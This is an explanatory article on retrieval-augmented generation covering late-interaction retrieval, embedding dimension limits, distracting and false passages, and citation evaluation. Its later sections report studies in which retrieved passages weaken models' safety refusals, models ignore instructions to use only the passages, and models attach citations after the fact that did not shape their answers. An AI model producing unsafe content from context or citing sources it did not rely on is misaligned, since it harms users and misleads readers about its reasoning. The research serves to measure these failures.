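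Suppose the toy case has four regions, centered on right, up, left and down. The question becomes (1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0), so only the first two blocks matter. Passage A has (1, 0) and (0, 1) in those blocks, which gives a dot product of 2.0. Passage B has (0.8, 0.6) in the right region and nothing in the upper one, so that vector fills both blocks and the dot product is 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4. Both results equal the MaxSim scores, but only because these regions suit the example. A different set of regions could separate a question vector from its best match. MUVERA therefore repeats the process with several random sets of regions and joins the resulting vectors. A system can then reorder the candidates by exact MaxSim.

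Another way to save space is to keep fewer vectors per passage, usually by merging similar ones. In *Simple Linear Corrections for Compression in Late Interaction*, Agarwal, Basu and Agrawal (2026) measured how much this reduced recall for ColBERTv2 on MS MARCO. Recall@10 fell from its original 68.8% by only about one point with 32 vectors per passage, but by more than 20 points with 4. A merged vector reflects the average of its tokens, whereas MaxSim is meant to find the best-matching token, so heavy merging gradually brings back the problem in the toy case. The researchers also trained a small correction to the scoring formula, which raised recall with 4 vectors by up to 22%.

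Instead of merging a passage's vectors, *EigenLI* (Archish S, Basu and colleagues, 2026) stores the main directions along which they lie and scores each question vector by how much of it falls along those directions. With 32 directions, this beat the best merging method by an average of 8.0% on ColBERTv2, but merging did better on a newer model, GTE-ModernColBERT. *EigenLI* also converts its representation into one vector of 8,256 numbers. This ranked passages much better than MUVERA's vectors of 10,240 numbers, with an average gain of about 70% in nDCG@10 for ColBERTv2. The gap would matter less in a system that uses these long vectors only to collect candidates.

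### What a single vector can't represent

These savings would be pointless if one ordinary embedding could do the same job. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, proved a limit on what it can do. Take a corpus of n passages, and suppose that for every possible set of k passages there must be a question that ranks exactly those k at the top. Suppose also that all vectors have length 1 and that the lowest score in the set must exceed every other score by at least 2γ. Then the number of dimensions d, meaning the numbers in each embedding, must satisfy

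$$d\;\geq\;\frac{\ln\binom{n}{k}}{\ln(1+1/\gamma)}$$

The proof works by fitting balls into a larger ball. If two questions must return different sets by this margin, their embeddings have to be at least 2γ apart. Balls of radius γ around the question embeddings therefore don't overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius 1 + γ. By volume, that ball has room for at most (1 + 1/γ)^d of them. Each set of k passages needs its own ball, so the number of sets can't exceed this limit.

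With γ at 0.1, which Weller and colleagues consider roughly typical, embeddings need at least 4 dimensions to represent all 4,950 possible pairs from a corpus of 100 passages. For a million passages, they need at least 52 dimensions for sets of 10, 425 for sets of 100 and 3,296 for sets of 1,000. Common embeddings have between several hundred and about 4,000 dimensions, so the theorem alone doesn't prevent a RAG system from retrieving the right ten passages.

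In practice, more dimensions are needed than this minimum. Weller and colleagues adjusted the vectors directly, without a language model, until every pair of passages could be the top two results. For 100 passages, they needed more than 18 dimensions rather than 4. Extending the trend far beyond the small cases they tested suggests that 768 dimensions would stop being enough at about 1.7 million passages, and 4,096 at about 250 million.

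The assumption about all possible sets is also strong. Nobody at the example company will ask a question whose only relevant passages are the holiday policy and the cafeteria menu. But people now give search systems questions that join several conditions with "and" and "or", and the passages relevant to such questions can form very odd sets.

Weller and colleagues built LIMIT, a dataset of very simple statements about who likes what, to test real models. For a question such as "Who likes apples?", the relevant documents are those of the two people who like apples. The questions cover every pair of documents from a small group. Leading single-vector models did badly, and training them on similar examples barely helped.

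Later papers disagree about why single-vector models fail on LIMIT. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which training for the task closed much of the gap between single-vector and late-interaction models. It also notes that nobody has proved that LIMIT's particular pairs require many dimensions. *Near-Optimal Dimension Lower Bounds for Single-Vector Embeddings of Maximum Inner Product Similarity* (Jayaram, Lin and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that attributes failures on data like LIMIT largely to differences from the models' training data and to scores that don't track relevance. LIMIT is good evidence that current embedding models can fail on easy questions, but weaker evidence that such failures are unavoidable.

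### The separation theorems of 2026

Three papers from 2026 compare the two designs directly by asking how long a single vector must be to replace a set of vectors. In *Multi-Vector Embeddings are Provably More Expressive than Single Vector Embeddings*, Jayaram (2026) requires the single vectors to reproduce every MaxSim score, divided by the number of question vectors, to within an error ε. For passages with up to m vectors each, he constructs a collection in which the single vectors need at least

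$$(\varepsilon^2 m)^{c/\varepsilon}$$

dimensions, for some constant c. The original passages need only 2m² numbers each. The result requires ε to be below 1/12 and m to be at least 1/ε². It holds even if someone chooses the single vectors after seeing all the data.

Jayaram, Lin and colleagues raised the exponent in the lower bound from about 1/ε to nearly 1/ε², for sufficiently large m. This almost matches what MUVERA achieves, so no method can do much better in the worst case. An automated system based on Google's Gemini model produced the first version of the proof, which the researchers then checked and edited.

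Neither result implies much about ordinary passages. With 150 vectors per passage and ε just below 1/12, ε²m is only about 1.04, and raising that to a moderate power still gives a small number. Jayaram's collection would also contain 2¹⁵⁰ passages, far more than anyone could store.

A retriever doesn't need to reproduce the scores if it can put the passages in the right order. Agarwal and colleagues proved that single vectors of modest length can separate all the relevant passages from the irrelevant ones in Jayaram's difficult case. Jayaram also proved that when the question has only one vector, a single vector can approximately preserve the ranking of passages with fewer dimensions than MUVERA's guarantee requires. The number of dimensions still grows quickly as the permitted error shrinks.

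Agarwal and colleagues then found a type of question for which the order itself is hard for single vectors. Each question has several requirements, and a document can meet each one in several ways. An example is a request for a garment that is black or cream, made of denim or satin, and suitable for the office or the beach. MaxSim suits such questions because it can use one question vector per requirement. The maximum shows whether the document offers any of the acceptable options, and the sum counts how many requirements it meets. With three requirements, a relevant document scores 3 units and any other document scores at most 2.

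For this family, late interaction needs a number of values that grows like m to the sixth power, while a single vector needs a number that grows exponentially with m. The theorem requires perfect separation of relevant from irrelevant documents for every question. Even in the smallest case, with two requirements, its construction uses about 772 million vectors per document. The theorem proves that the two designs differ in principle, but it does not give a length at which a real embedding fails.

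The researchers therefore built a more realistic test called ANDOR, with 50,000 descriptions of clothing and questions with seven to nine requirements. Two products satisfy each question, and many others fail just one requirement. Without extra training, GTE-ModernColBERT's recall@2 was 81% higher than that of the best single-vector model, Cohere Embed v4. After training on ANDOR, its recall@2 was still about twice that of the two single-vector models trained the same way.

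The researchers' most useful comparison used Jina Embeddings v4, which can output either one vector or a vector per token. They trained both outputs together from the same starting point. Recall@2 was 105% higher with token vectors, and recall@100 was 62% higher. The joint training rules out most differences in training as an explanation, but not differences in size. The single vector has 2,048 numbers, while the token vectors for a 150-token description have 19,200 in total. A shop could avoid the problem by storing color and fabric in a database and filtering on them.

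### Current models

The gap is small on more typical searches. *UIBK-Embedding* (Abdallah, Ali and Jatowt, 2026) collected results on BEIR, a group of 15 public search tests, for models with at most 250 million parameters. The scores below are nDCG@10 on a scale of 0 to 100. In ArguAna, the query is an entire argument and the task is to find a counterargument. HotpotQA has questions that combine facts from different Wikipedia pages.

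| Model | Vectors | BEIR average | ArguAna | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gte-modernbert-base | One | 55.19 | 74.56 | 70.39 |
| GTE-ModernColBERT | One per token | 54.75 | 47.52 | 77.48 |
| DenseOn | One | 56.20 | 54.65 | 74.51 |
| LateOn | One per token | 57.22 | 50.52 | 79.98 |
| UIBK-Embedding-v1 | Both | 59.79 | 56.56 | 81.50 |

GTE-ModernColBERT was made from gte-modernbert-base and scores slightly lower on average, but each model does much better than the other in some cases. Abdallah and colleagues explain that one vector works better when a long query has to match as a whole, and token vectors work better when the match depends on a single name or phrase.

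Their own model combines the two by adding three vectors for the whole text to the list of token vectors. An extra number in each vector prevents MaxSim from matching a token with one of these three, so an existing late-interaction index can store and search the combined list without modification. Some of the model's lead over LateOn comes from reading longer documents, and the lead shrank from 2.6 points to 1.2 on a version of BEIR without material from the training data. Larger models can also reach higher scores in other ways. Among the 156 models with complete BEIR results, all those that scored higher than this one had at least 1.5 billion parameters.

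Developers usually make a late-interaction model by briefly training a finished single-vector model further. In *ColBERT-Zero*, Chaffin, Arnaboldi and colleagues (2026) tested whether it helps to introduce token vectors earlier in training. Using them only in the final distillation stage gave a BEIR average of 54.09, using them in the last two stages gave 55.12, and using them in all three gave 55.43. Training with token vectors in all three stages took 408 processor-hours, compared with 40 for the last two.

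The single-vector model trained on the same data scored 52.89 without distillation. Before distillation, the model trained with token vectors throughout scored only 51.81, so some of late interaction's published advantage may come from the extra training.

These newer models do not use ColBERT's blanks, because the faster software that runs them produces no usable embeddings for masked tokens. Chaffin and colleagues found that putting a short label, such as "search_query:", in front of each text raised the average score from 54.61 to 55.43. They suspect that the label's tokens serve part of the blanks' purpose, but they could not separate this from other effects.

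Late interaction can also search images of pages. ColPali and its successors use a model that handles both images and text. It computes one vector for each small patch of a page image, while the question still gets one vector per token. MaxSim then works as before. A scanned leave policy with its figures in a table needs no text extraction, which could scramble the table. Clavié and colleagues describe early results in which ColPali outperformed every other type of retriever.

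Page images take up far more space than text. ColQwen3, a recent model for page images, produces about 1,250 vectors of 320 numbers for each page. At 2 bytes per number, 100,000 pages would take 80 GB. Compression is therefore more valuable for page images than for text. Agarwal, Basu and Agrawal's scoring correction raised the average recall@10 of a compressed ColPali model by 1.0% to 10.2%, depending on the compression method and the number of vectors kept.

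### Do better rankings give better answers?

Researchers need to change only the retriever, keeping the language model, the prompt and the number of passages fixed, to find out whether a better retriever improves the final answers. Lewis and colleagues did this when they compared a learned retriever with BM25, but neither retriever used late interaction. Khattab and Zaharia, Chaffin and colleagues, and Abdallah and colleagues measured rankings rather than answers.

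The nearest evidence comes from BrowseComp-Plus, a test in which a language model runs repeated searches to answer difficult questions. Clavié and colleagues cite it as evidence that the choice of retriever strongly affects such systems. Agarwal and colleagues report that late-interaction models lead on it, and Archish S and colleagues mention a small one that beat much larger single-vector models. These results suggest that good token-level retrieval helps with difficult research tasks. But the competing models also differ in their training, so the results don't show how much of the benefit comes from late interaction itself.

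For simpler questions, the effect depends on whether the new retriever finds passages that the old one missed. At the invented rates from the first section, where the model answers correctly 85% of the time with the evidence and 10% without it, each additional percentage point of recall adds 0.75 points of accuracy. In 2020, ColBERT raised recall@50 on MS MARCO to 82.9%, from 59.2% with the better-tuned BM25. If a system put all 50 passages into the prompt, that increase would raise accuracy by almost 18 points.

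The differences between current models may matter much less. If a question has one relevant passage, moving it from third place to first doubles its nDCG@10 from 0.5 to 1, but a system that puts the top five passages into the prompt would give the language model that passage either way. A company choosing between two retrievers would learn more by running both on a few hundred of its own questions and counting the correct answers.

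## How can genuine passages lead to a wrong or unsafe answer?

Retrieval can lead to a wrong or unsafe answer even when every document is genuine and the search works as intended. The passages may lack some of the evidence needed, resemble an answer without containing one, contradict each other, or be false. They can also lead a model to answer harmful questions that it would otherwise refuse.

### Passages without enough evidence

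Suppose the assistant's search returns only the holiday policy and the wiki page for new parents. Both are related to the question, but nobody could work out from them how long parental leave is. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, call such a context insufficient. They define a context as sufficient if it supports a plausible answer to the question, and insufficient if its information is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory.

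In one of their examples, the passage "Ali lives in Paris" is not enough to answer the question "What country does Ali live in?" because there is also a Paris in Texas. The context becomes sufficient if it adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille.

The test needs no reference answer, so a system can run it on live questions. Joren and colleagues had the language model Gemini 1.5 Pro apply the definition to 115 deliberately difficult cases, and its labels matched the human labels in 93% of them.

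The test does not check whether the answer is true. The 2022 leave policy counts as sufficient context on its own because it supports the answer "12 weeks". A passage that states 20 weeks but has lost the exception for new employees also counts as sufficient. Only someone who already knew about the exception would notice it was missing.

Joren and colleagues then sorted model responses on three public test sets into correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions. Two of the sets have questions that require combining several facts. When the context was insufficient, the leading models of the time still answered correctly 35–62% of the time. Most of these correct answers probably came from parametric knowledge, but some were lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions, and in others the passage supplied one fact and the model supplied the rest. When the models were not correct, they often gave a wrong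 answer instead of abstaining.

Adding passages also made the models less likely to abstain:

| Model | Abstentions without passages | Abstentions with passages |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52.0% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |

Some of this drop is desirable, since the passages turn many abstentions into correct answers. The rest is a problem. Joren and colleagues suggest that any context may make a model more confident, whether or not it contains the answer. Better retrieval would not solve this completely, because even with sufficient context the models usually gave more wrong answers than abstentions.

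Abstaining whenever the context is insufficient would lose the 35–62% of correct answers. Joren and colleagues instead combined the sufficiency label with the model's own estimate of its chance of being right. A simple statistical model used both to predict wrong answers, and the system abstained when the risk was above a chosen threshold. A hospital could set a strict threshold and accept more unanswered questions.

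This raised the share of correct answers by 2–10% among the questions the system answered. It did not help the small model Gemma 27B on the hardest test set, where the model was rarely right. Training models on examples with the answer "I don't know" worked less well, and the trained models still gave wrong answers more often than they abstained.

### Passages that distract

A passage without the answer can do harm even when the right passage is next to it. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, measured this harm in two steps. First, they gave a model a question q and a single passage p that did not contain the answer, with an instruction to output "NO-RESPONSE" if the answer was missing. The distracting effect is the probability that the model answers anyway:

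$$DE_q(p)=1-P(\text{NO-RESPONSE}\mid q,p)$$

A passage counted as a hard distractor if this value was above 0.8 and a weak one if it was below 0.2. The measure is imperfect because a model may answer from parametric knowledge without being misled by the passage. It is more reliable for comparing passages on the same question. The seven models tested largely agreed on which passages were the most distracting.

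Second, the researchers put one distractor in the prompt with the correct passage. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on Natural Questions for four of the models, whose names end with their size in billions of parameters.

| Model | Correct passage only | With a weak distractor | With a hard distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.6 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| Falcon-3-3B | 78.5 | 74.1 | 67.1 |
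| Qwen-2.5-7B | 82.4 | 80.4 | 73.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.1 | 80.1 | 75.2 |

The largest model lost the least, but it still lost almost six points to a single passage.

To find out what makes a passage distracting, Amiraz and colleagues had a separate model write several kinds. Passages that only discussed a related topic did the least harm. The most distracting kind, on average, mentioned a wrong answer along with a disclaimer. For example, Falcon-3-3B was asked which film features the song "On the Road Again". The correct passage named *Honeysuckle Rose*, and the distractor described the song's first appearance in *Smokey and the Bandit II* as a popular misconception. The model answered "Smokey and the Bandit II". A company notice that reads "Contrary to rumor, parental leave is not 30 weeks" could mislead a small model in the same way.

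Ordinary search results were at least as distracting as most of these invented passages. An irrelevant passage ranks at the top because it looks like an answer, and this resemblance can also mislead the language model. Reranking strengthens the effect because the irrelevant passages that remain near the top have passed a second, stricter comparison with the question.

Reranking can still be worthwhile, because it also brings in more correct passages. In *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen 2.5 7B with the top five passages from BM25, and a reranker raised its accuracy from 51.2% to 59.3%. However, they found that over 60% of questions had at least one hard distractor in the top ten embedding search results.

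Amiraz and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on 800 questions with highly distracting passages. On Natural Questions items for which no passage contained the answer, the model's accuracy was 32.0%, compared with 19.9% after training on ordinary reranked results. When a passage did contain the answer, training on distracting passages gave lower accuracy than training on ordinary results, 59.8% compared with 63.2%.

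The improvement on questions without evidence comes from parametric knowledge, so it would not help with a question about the company's parental leave. For that question, the assistant should say that it could not find the answer.

### The position of a passage

In 2023, Liu and colleagues found that language models used a passage best when it came at the beginning or end of the prompt and worst when it came in the middle, an effect they called "lost in the middle". For GPT-3.5, moving the passage with the answer to the middle could lower accuracy by more than 20 points.

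Training may cause this pattern. Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in a paper also called *Lost in the Middle*, found that tasks that require recalling information from anywhere in a long text favor the beginning, while tasks that depend on recent text favor the end. Training on both kinds of task produced the dip in the middle.

The effect of a document's position is now much smaller. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, placed one document containing the answer at five different positions among 19 others. In English, the accuracy gap between the best and worst positions was 6.8 points for Qwen3-1.7B but only 2.1 for GPT-5.2 and 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4. With 500 questions, two points is about ten answers, so chance may explain part of the remaining gap. The gap was larger in some other languages, reaching 6.2 points for DeepSeek-V4 in Arabic. Models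 that wrote out a long chain of reasoning before answering were more consistent across positions.

These were easy conditions, because Li and colleagues chose the other 19 documents at random. Cuconasu and colleagues used more realistic distractors, although with older models. In a controlled test with five passages, Qwen 2.5 7B scored between 79.0% and 82.7%, depending on where the relevant passage was. When the researchers put a hard distractor in the last position, accuracy fell to between 71.5% and 73.2%, so the distractor mattered more than the position of the relevant passage.

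Distractors also do more harm at the beginning or end of the prompt, which limits what a developer can gain by rearranging passages. Moving the highest-ranked passages to those positions helps the model use the correct one, but it also moves the worst distractors there. Cuconasu and colleagues compared several such arrangements on real search results, and none did significantly better than a random order.

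Smaller models may still need special training. *Make Position Uninformative* (2026) describes a method that improved accuracy at the passage position where models did worst, for models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The paper also points out that if the hardest distractors always come first in the training data, a model can learn to discount early passages, even though a search engine usually puts its best results there.

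### When sources disagree

Without their titles, the two leave policies contradict each other, so the assistant should report both 20 weeks and 12 weeks or say that it can't tell which is right.

Reasoning before answering seems to help models handle conflicting documents. Li and colleagues examined cases in which DeepSeek-V3.2 did better with extended reasoning than without it. In 38.4% of them, the version without reasoning had failed to compare or reconcile documents that conflicted.

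Passages can also conflict with the model's parametric knowledge. US federal law guarantees many employees 12 weeks of unpaid leave, so a model trained on a lot of American text may associate parental leave with 12 weeks before it receives any passage. At this company, that association would favor the outdated policy.

Researchers can test whether a system relies more on the documents or on its parametric knowledge by changing a fact in the documents and leaving the model as it is. Lewis and colleagues' index swap was a similar test, but the facts had changed in the real world. The system's parametric knowledge was the same with both indexes, so the change in its answers shows that it mostly followed the documents.

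Other researchers insert false facts into passages. The RAAT dataset, for instance, changes the figure for the worldwide earnings of *Titanic*. Zeng, Gupta and colleagues (2025) object in *Worse than Zero-shot?* that such a change would probably mislead a person too. A model that repeats the false number has read the passage correctly but wrongly trusted it, and the text may give no reason to doubt it.

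Models can also rely too little on the passages. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, gave 11 models harmless questions with five randomly chosen Wikipedia passages and told them to use only those passages. A model that did so should have answered almost nothing correctly. Phi-3-Medium was right 28.8% of the time and Llama-2-70B 21.1%, while GPT-4o scored 2.9% and Llama-3-8B 0.3%. These figures probably understate how often the models ignored the instruction, because they leave out wrong answers based on what the models had learned in training.

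It would be simpler if one source always deserved priority. Suppose that the passages and the model's parametric knowledge disagree on 100 questions, with these invented results:

| Type of question | Number | Passage is right | Parametric knowledge is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company rules, with passages from its policies | 60 | 54 | 1 |
| Well-known public facts, with passages from web forums | 40 | 14 | 22 |

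Always trusting the passage gives 68 correct answers, and always trusting the model gives 23. Using the passages for company rules and the model's own knowledge for public facts gives 54 + 22 = 76. Choosing correctly between them for every question would give 91, which is higher because some policies are out of date and some forum posts are right. To come closer to 91, a system needs information about each passage, such as who wrote it, when, and whether anything has replaced it.

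### Sincere but false passages

People often write false things without intending to deceive a search system. Zeng and colleagues built a test called RAGuard from such material. It has 2,648 claims by US presidential candidates from 2000 to 2024, with true or false verdicts based on the fact-checking site PolitiFact. The researchers searched Reddit for each claim and collected 16,331 posts in total.

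They labeled each post by its effect on GPT-4 when it was the only context provided. A post counted as supporting if GPT-4 reached the right verdict, misleading if it reached the wrong one, and unrelated if GPT-4 classified the post as irrelevant to its decision. Of the posts, 16.4% were supporting, 11.1% were misleading and the rest were unrelated. Few of the misleading posts contained an outright falsehood. More often they left something out or slanted the facts.

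Without any posts, the eight models in the test judged 56.9% to 74.5% of the claims correctly, compared with about 50% for guessing. All of them did worse when they could retrieve posts from the collection, even though it had more supporting posts than misleading ones. Human annotators did better than the models.

These results show that a system can lose accuracy by searching a poor source for facts it already had, but not that retrieval usually lowers accuracy. Political arguments on Reddit are an unusually bad source. PolitiFact had also published its verdicts on many of the claims before the models' training ended, so the models may have memorized some of those verdicts. That would make their scores without retrieval higher than they would be on new claims. The "misleading" label is also specific to GPT-4, because it marks posts that led that model to a wrong answer.

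RAGuard has no separate category for satire. Suppose an employee adds an April Fools' joke to the staff wiki, announcing that every new parent gets a year off. Colleagues would recognize the joke from its date and the rest of the page, but the indexing program may have stored the sentence without either.

Outdated passages were true when written, so they often have the right tone and author and an exact figure. A model has little way to tell that a passage is outdated unless it has a date or the prompt includes the newer version. Even a date may not be enough, since an old document can still be in force.

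### How retrieval weakens refusals

Developers train general-purpose models to refuse requests for harmful content, such as malware. An and colleagues tested whether models still refuse when they are given retrieved passages. They asked 11 models 5,592 harmful questions from public test sets, first without passages and then with five passages that BM25 selected from about 20 million Wikipedia paragraphs. Another model, Llama Guard 2, judged whether each response was unsafe.

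Eight of the 11 models behaved markedly differently with retrieval, mostly by giving more unsafe responses. For Llama-3-8B, the share of unsafe responses rose from 0.3% to 9.2%. It gave unsafe responses in 7 of 16 risk categories without retrieval and in all 16 with it.

The passages themselves were mostly harmless. BM25 retrieves passages for harmful queries too, but it found at least one unsafe passage for only 5.3% of the questions, most of them about malware. The next table gives the percentage of unsafe responses with and without such passages.

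| Model | No passages | Only safe passages | At least one unsafe passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3 | 0.7 | 6.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3 | 7.9 | 31.5 |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4 | 2.2 | 15.9 |
| GPT-4o | 3.6 | 11.4 | 38.3 |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 20.5 | 35.0 | 73.9 |

Unsafe passages make an unsafe response much more likely, but they are rare. For Llama-3-8B, the overall rate is

0.947 × 7.9% + 0.053 × 31.5% = 7.5% + 1.7% = 9.2%.

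About 82% of its unsafe responses therefore occurred when all the retrieved passages were safe. Removing harmful documents from the corpus would have prevented fewer than one in five of these responses.

An and colleagues read a sample of these cases and found two patterns. Sometimes the model used harmless information for a harmful purpose. For example, it drew on a passage about how to counter climate change denial to write a speech promoting denial. In other cases the model added harmful details from its parametric knowledge, although it had been told to use only the passages.

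The researchers suspect that safety training does not carry over well to RAG because most of it uses direct requests, whereas a RAG prompt asks the model to summarize documents. Once the model begins to answer, it may draw on everything it has learned. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments did not test it directly. Even one passage could change a model's behavior, and more passages tended to increase the number of unsafe responses.

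A low rate can be misleading. Gemma-7B seemed to handle retrieval well, but it also refused 22.2% of harmless questions whose answers were in the passages. Its low rate was apparently due to poor ability to find information in documents.

In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) repeated the comparison on five open models, most of them newer, with tighter control over the passages. They used 346 harmful questions whose answers appear in Wikipedia, and gave the models the documents directly so that search quality could not affect the results. The table gives the percentage of questions that each model answered accurately, which is not quite the same as the percentage of harmful responses.

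| Model | No documents | A document with the answer | Related documents without it | Random documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7 | 74.9 | 8.7 | 2.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4 | 41.3 | 4.3 | 0.3 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0 | 90.7 | 18.8 | 0.9 |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4 | 41.0 | 12.7 | 3.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9 | 82.9 | 17.3 | 2.3 |

Three automated judges also rated the responses for harm, and a response counted as unsafe if at least two agreed. Every model gave unsafe responses most often when a document contained the answer. With related documents that did not contain it, Gemma, Llama and Ministral returned roughly to their original rates or below, while Phi-4 stayed slightly above its original rate and Qwen clearly above. Random documents made all five models safer than no documents, so a longer prompt alone does not explain the weaker refusals.

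These results only partly support the earlier finding about safe passages, perhaps because the questions differed. Indira Saravanan and Fraser asked for specific facts and left out requests to write harmful content, such as the speech promoting climate change denial. A harmless document can help a model write such a speech, but if the model doesn't know a specific fact, the document has to supply it. The two studies also used different models and judges, so the comparison is inconclusive. Neither tested a commercial model newer than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Indira Saravanan and Fraser avoided commercial models because their questions would have broken the providers' terms of service.

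Both studies show that a safety test without retrieval is a poor substitute for one with it. Qwen ranked third for safety among the five models when tested without documents, but last when it had a document containing the answer. The reason for a refusal also matters, because a model that refuses only because its documents lack the information may answer once someone adds the right document to the corpus. Without documents, Phi-4 refused a question about causing fatal car accidents because the request was harmful. When it received random documents about gardening, it replied that they did not contain the information.

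## Do the cited sources support the answer?

Many RAG systems cite a source after each sentence so that readers can check it. This makes an answer look reliable, but three separate things can be right or wrong:

- whether the answer is true
- whether the passages in the prompt support it, which is what faithfulness measures
- whether the cited document supports it

Each can hold without the other two, as these invented replies to the parental leave question show.

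| Passages in the prompt | Answer and citation | True | Faithful | Citation supports it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both leave policies, wiki page | 20 weeks, citing the current policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Holiday policy, wiki page | 20 weeks (a lucky guess), citing the wiki page | Yes | No | No |
| Both leave policies, wiki page | 12 weeks, citing the wiki page | No | Yes | No |
| Holiday policy, wiki page | 12 weeks (a guess), citing the 2022 policy | No | No | Yes |

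The last case can occur if the system writes its answer first and then runs another search to find a source for it.

The most likely error at this company is an answer that accurately repeats "12 weeks" from the 2022 policy and cites that policy. An employee who opens the source will find the figure there and may not notice that it is out of date.

### Citation precision and recall

Citation precision is the share of citations that support their sentences. Citation recall is the share of sentences that have a supporting citation. Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, count full support as 1, partial support as 0.5 and no support as 0. The example below applies this scoring to a four-sentence answer based on the three passages in the original prompt.

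| Sentence | Citation | Support | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees may take 20 weeks of paid parental leave. | Passage 1 | Full | 1 |
| Agree on who will cover your projects at least three months ahead. | Passage 3 | Partial | 0.5 |
| The 2022 policy granted 12 weeks. | Passage 1 | None | 0 |
| You can split the leave into two blocks. | None | None | 0 |

Precision divides the total by the three citations, and recall divides it by the four sentences:

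precision = (1 + 0.5 + 0) / 3 = 0.50

recall = (1 + 0.5 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.375

Faithfulness is higher than either because Passage 2 supports the sentence about the 2022 policy, even though the answer cites Passage 1. The score is therefore (1 + 0.5 + 1 + 0) / 4 = 0.625.

A system can keep its precision high by citing sources only for its safest sentences. One entrant in the competition that Thakur and colleagues describe scored 0.70 for precision but only 0.45 for recall because it left many sentences without a citation.

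High precision can also come from citing sources for trivial facts. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) give the example of someone who asks how long Gabby is in a coma in *The Choice*. The answer cites sources for the title and the word "novel", but not for "three months", the only fact the person wanted.

### How people and models check support

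TREC is a yearly series of competitions for search systems. In its 2024 RAG track, entrants had to split their answers into sentences and cite passages from a collection of 113 million. A sentence is a convenient unit, but it can contain several claims, so the graders needed a label for partial support. Smaller units can be too short to check, because a single word such as "novel" makes no clear claim on its own.

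Trained human judges read each sentence with its first cited passage and chose one of the three labels. GPT-4o did the same from a short written instruction. The comparison covered 45 sets of answers to 36 questions.

When people worked from scratch, they and GPT-4o chose the same label for 56% of 6,742 pairs. This agreement is modest, since they would have agreed about 34% of the time if both had assigned labels at random in the proportions they actually used. GPT-4o also chose "no support" less often, for 18% of the pairs compared with 35% for the human judges. With the weights above, the pairs average 0.64 by GPT-4o's labels and 0.53 by the human judges' labels.

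On another 4,165 pairs, people saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own, and agreement rose to 72%. Some of that increase probably came from people deferring to the model rather than judging better.

The human labels weren't a reliable standard either. Thakur and colleagues had another person label 537 of the pairs on which GPT-4o and the original judges disagreed. Among pairs that people had first labeled from scratch, this person agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the original judge 31% of the time. Some judges had missed relevant text in the middle or at the end of a passage. GPT-4o sometimes labeled a pair "partial support" when the passage only shared the sentence's theme.

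Despite these disagreements, GPT-4o and the human judges ranked the competing systems in a similar order. A judging model of that quality is useful for comparing two systems over thousands of citations, but much less useful for deciding whether a single citation is sound. Adding another model may not help much, since Llama 3.1 agreed with GPT-4o far more often than with the human judges. Newer models may be better judges, but their judgments also need to be compared with careful human ones.

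### Citations added after the fact

A correct citation doesn't prove that the model used the source. The model may answer from knowledge stored in its parameters and then attach a plausible-looking passage, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalization. They call a citation faithful only if the document both supports the statement and influenced it, a stricter requirement than faithfulness to the supplied passages.

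How the model arrived at its answer can matter even if the source supports it. Suppose the model associates parental leave with 12 weeks because of American law, answers "12 weeks" and attaches the 2022 policy. The employee takes the policy as independent confirmation of a figure the model would have given anyway. If the personnel department then changed the figure in the policy, the model might still answer "12 weeks".

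Wallat and colleagues tested for this with Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model trained to answer from documents with citations. They had it answer questions from the Natural Questions dataset using five passages. They then copied a few words from a cited statement in the answer into a different passage and ran the model again. The added words were usually a fragment such as "Emperor penguin", which doesn't support the statement by itself, so a model that cites passages for their meaning should not cite the altered one.

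Among answers that repeated the original statement, Command R+ cited the altered passage 12% of the time when it was a random document, 57% when it was a document the model had classified as relevant but not cited, and 55% when it was one the model had already cited for something else.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and added a control that measured how often the model cited the same passage without the extra words. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary.

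These are their results on Natural Questions:

| Altered passage | Cited with the extra words | Cited without them |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved but not cited originally | 52 of 371 (14%) | 0 of 371 |
| Taken from another question | 40 of 371 (11%) | 0 of 371 |
| Originally cited for another sentence, counting citations anywhere in the answer | 58 of 69 (84%) | 69 of 69 (100%) |

The 84% is uninformative because the researchers had selected passages that the model already cited, so the rate in the control, without the extra words, had to be 100%. When they counted only citations for the copied statement, the rate was 13%. Wallat and colleagues had no such control, so their 55% is hard to interpret.

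For retrieved passages that the model had not cited, the rates were 9.1% and 14.8% on two other sets of questions about Wikipedia, and 2.9% on a set based on web pages. It is unclear why these rates are lower than the 57% for Command R+, because the studies used different models, citation formats and counting methods.

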